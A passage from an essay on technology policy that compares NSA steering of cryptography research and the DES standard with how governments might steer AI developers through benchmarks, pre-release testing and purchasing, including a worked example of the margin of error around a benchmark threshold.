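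Standards had less effect when they conflicted with what companies already did. The National Academies contrast the success of DES with the hostile response to the Clipper chip's standard and to the federal signature standard, neither of which matched existing industry practice. RSA was already the usual choice for signatures when the NSA kept it out of the federal standard. The agency may still have slowed the market somewhat, since buyers tend to hesitate without a widely accepted standard.

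Inman's later views make the slow spread look less like a success for the country. When asked in 2014 whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make ciphers available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design. Wallerstein had recorded a similar concern in 1982, that too much secrecy about ciphers could leave American businesses' data open to sabotage.

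Hellman also had regrets, mainly about his motives. He felt he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right, and he realized this only when he saw a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb. He still thought he would have done most of the same things.

### Cryptography and AI compared

Wallerstein doubted that the voluntary review of cryptography papers would work in other sciences. The field was small, the NSA understood it because it used ciphers itself, and few papers caused problems. AI differs from the cryptography of the 1970s on most of the conditions that gave the NSA its influence:

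| Condition | Public cryptography in the 1970s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Mostly in the NSA; fewer than 50 researchers outside it | Mostly in companies, with some in universities and governments |
| Research money | Nearly all from a few US agencies | Companies, philanthropists and several governments |
| What spreads a standard | Federal purchasing and banks' need for a common cipher | European law, state laws and purchasing rules |
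| What outsiders can check | The full cipher, but not the reasons for its design | Published methods and some tests, but not private or classified questions |
| Who has to go along | A few dozen researchers and, for DES, one company | Far more researchers, but only a few leading developers |

The NSA's knowledge of computer attacks gives it something like its old advantage when it tests a model's cyber skills. It has no such advantage on most other questions about AI, such as whether a hiring system discriminates. Companies also know more than any agency about how they trained their models, so the government depends on them for much of the information it needs.

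Banks had to exchange messages, so each bank that adopted DES gave the others another reason to adopt it. AI tests don't spread this way, because two developers can test their models differently and still sell them to the same customer. An official test therefore usually needs a law or a large buyer to spread it.

Outside checking is harder for AI than for ciphers, even when a test is public, because models change so fast. Landau notes that Mitsuru Matsui discovered linear cryptanalysis 18 years after the government proposed DES. The discovery still mattered because people were using the same cipher. A flaw found in a model's test results after 18 years would come too late to matter, because the model would no longer be in use. Faults in secret tests may also persist for as long as the tests are used. NIST's retrospective gives examples from cryptography, including secret ciphers for mobile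 phones and video discs that turned out to be insecure after they were in wide use.

Reviewing AI papers as the NSA reviewed cryptography papers would be impractical. At 100 cryptography papers a year, the agency could have read them all by reviewing about two a week. Rivest's figures for cryptography imply about 15 a week, and AI is a far larger field. Even in cryptography, Inman recalled, the voluntary system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for ciphers multiplied.

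Only a few companies build leading AI models, and five of the largest American developers have already agreed to let the government examine their models before release. In this respect, the developers are more like the cryptographers of 1982 than AI researchers are. A government would therefore have a better chance of influencing AI through model releases than through papers, and the US government has concentrated on releases.

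### Why a benchmark is weaker than a cipher standard

A cipher standard fixes what people use. A customer who bought a DES chip got a 56-bit key whether or not the manufacturer thought it was long enough. A benchmark only measures a product that somebody has already designed. The developer can decline to run it, publish a more flattering test alongside it, or argue that it measures the wrong thing. A popular benchmark may still influence what developers work on, but it does not specify how to build a model.

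A benchmark becomes binding when someone with power over the developer attaches a consequence to the score. A government department could refuse to buy a model that scores below a set level, or a regulator could accept a passing score as proof that a company had obeyed the law. The classified cyber benchmark is nearly binding, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold has strong reasons to accept an early review.

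Once a score has consequences, the test's margin of error matters much more. NBS could check a DES chip exactly, because each combination of key and message has only one correct result. A benchmark usually samples a model's abilities. Suppose that a rule applies to any model that scores 50 percent or more on a test of 600 questions, and that a model would answer 52 percent of all such questions correctly. The standard error of its score is

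√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.020

or two percentage points, about the same as its distance from the threshold. The model would have roughly a one-in-six chance of scoring below 50 percent and escaping the rule by luck. An agency could reduce the danger by asking more questions or by examining borderline models more closely.

### Three views of steering

Supporters of steering can argue that it does less harm than a ban when the government is wrong. A successful ban on public-key cryptography would have deprived businesses of methods that later protected online trade. Critics of DES were free to attack its key length, publish the design of a key-search machine and recommend triple encryption. The government could also steer research when it could not ban publication, because lawyers doubted that it could constitutionally license papers, and Hellman expected researchers to spread their results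 in talks anyway. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, said of voluntary review: "That's really the best anyone has been able to come up with." In AI, a government can pay for work on safety without first deciding which papers are too dangerous to publish.

But the milder method may have worked partly because the government also had a harsher one available. IBM could have refused the NSA's advice on the key, but it also wanted to export its products. AI developers can refuse an early review, but they have seen the effects of export controls. If companies cooperate because they fear compulsion, "voluntary" cooperation is closer to a ban than the word suggests, and the case for steering as a separate, gentler method is weaker.

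Critics who regard steering as restriction without accountability object more to how decisions are made than to how severe they are. People can read a law and challenge it in court, but a researcher whose proposal fails may never learn that an intelligence agency objected. Stanford Magazine reports that Hellman and his colleagues realized they could win the argument with the NSA as long as it took place in public. A public argument is difficult when outsiders don't know what the agency has asked for. In a 1979 speech, Inman called the charge that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". The Senate staff had already disclosed that the agency favoured a shorter key, but the public did not learn that it had wanted only 48 bits until the NSA declassified its history decades later, after NIST had chosen another cipher. The White House's refusal to release its framework for testing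 AI models leaves outsiders in a similar position.

Bans, however, can be just as unaccountable, as George Davida's unexplained secrecy order showed. Governments can also use grants and standards openly. John Pasta of the NSF insisted that applicants could read the NSA's comments on their proposals, and NIST published its reasons for choosing AES. These examples suggest that the critics are really objecting to secrecy, which a government can reduce without giving up grants and standards. Their objection is strongest where openness would defeat the purpose, as it would if the government published the questions in a classified test.

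Neither argument matters much if the government cannot influence developers. AI companies pay for their own research, employ many of the leading experts, run their own tests and can choose which scores to publish. NIST's small testing centre needs their consent to examine unreleased models. Official approval may not be enough to persuade them either, as the failure of the Clipper chip showed.

IBM is the best counterexample, because it paid to develop and test its own cipher but still accepted a shorter key. The NSA could influence IBM because it controlled two things the company needed, a favourable evaluation and permission to export. Governments can influence AI companies in the same way through purchasing, liability law and access to markets. They have much less to offer or withhold when a developer is abroad and gives its model away. NIST's centre can test the models of the Chinese company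 DeepSeek and publish a warning about them, but it cannot expect DeepSeek to agree to a 30-day wait.
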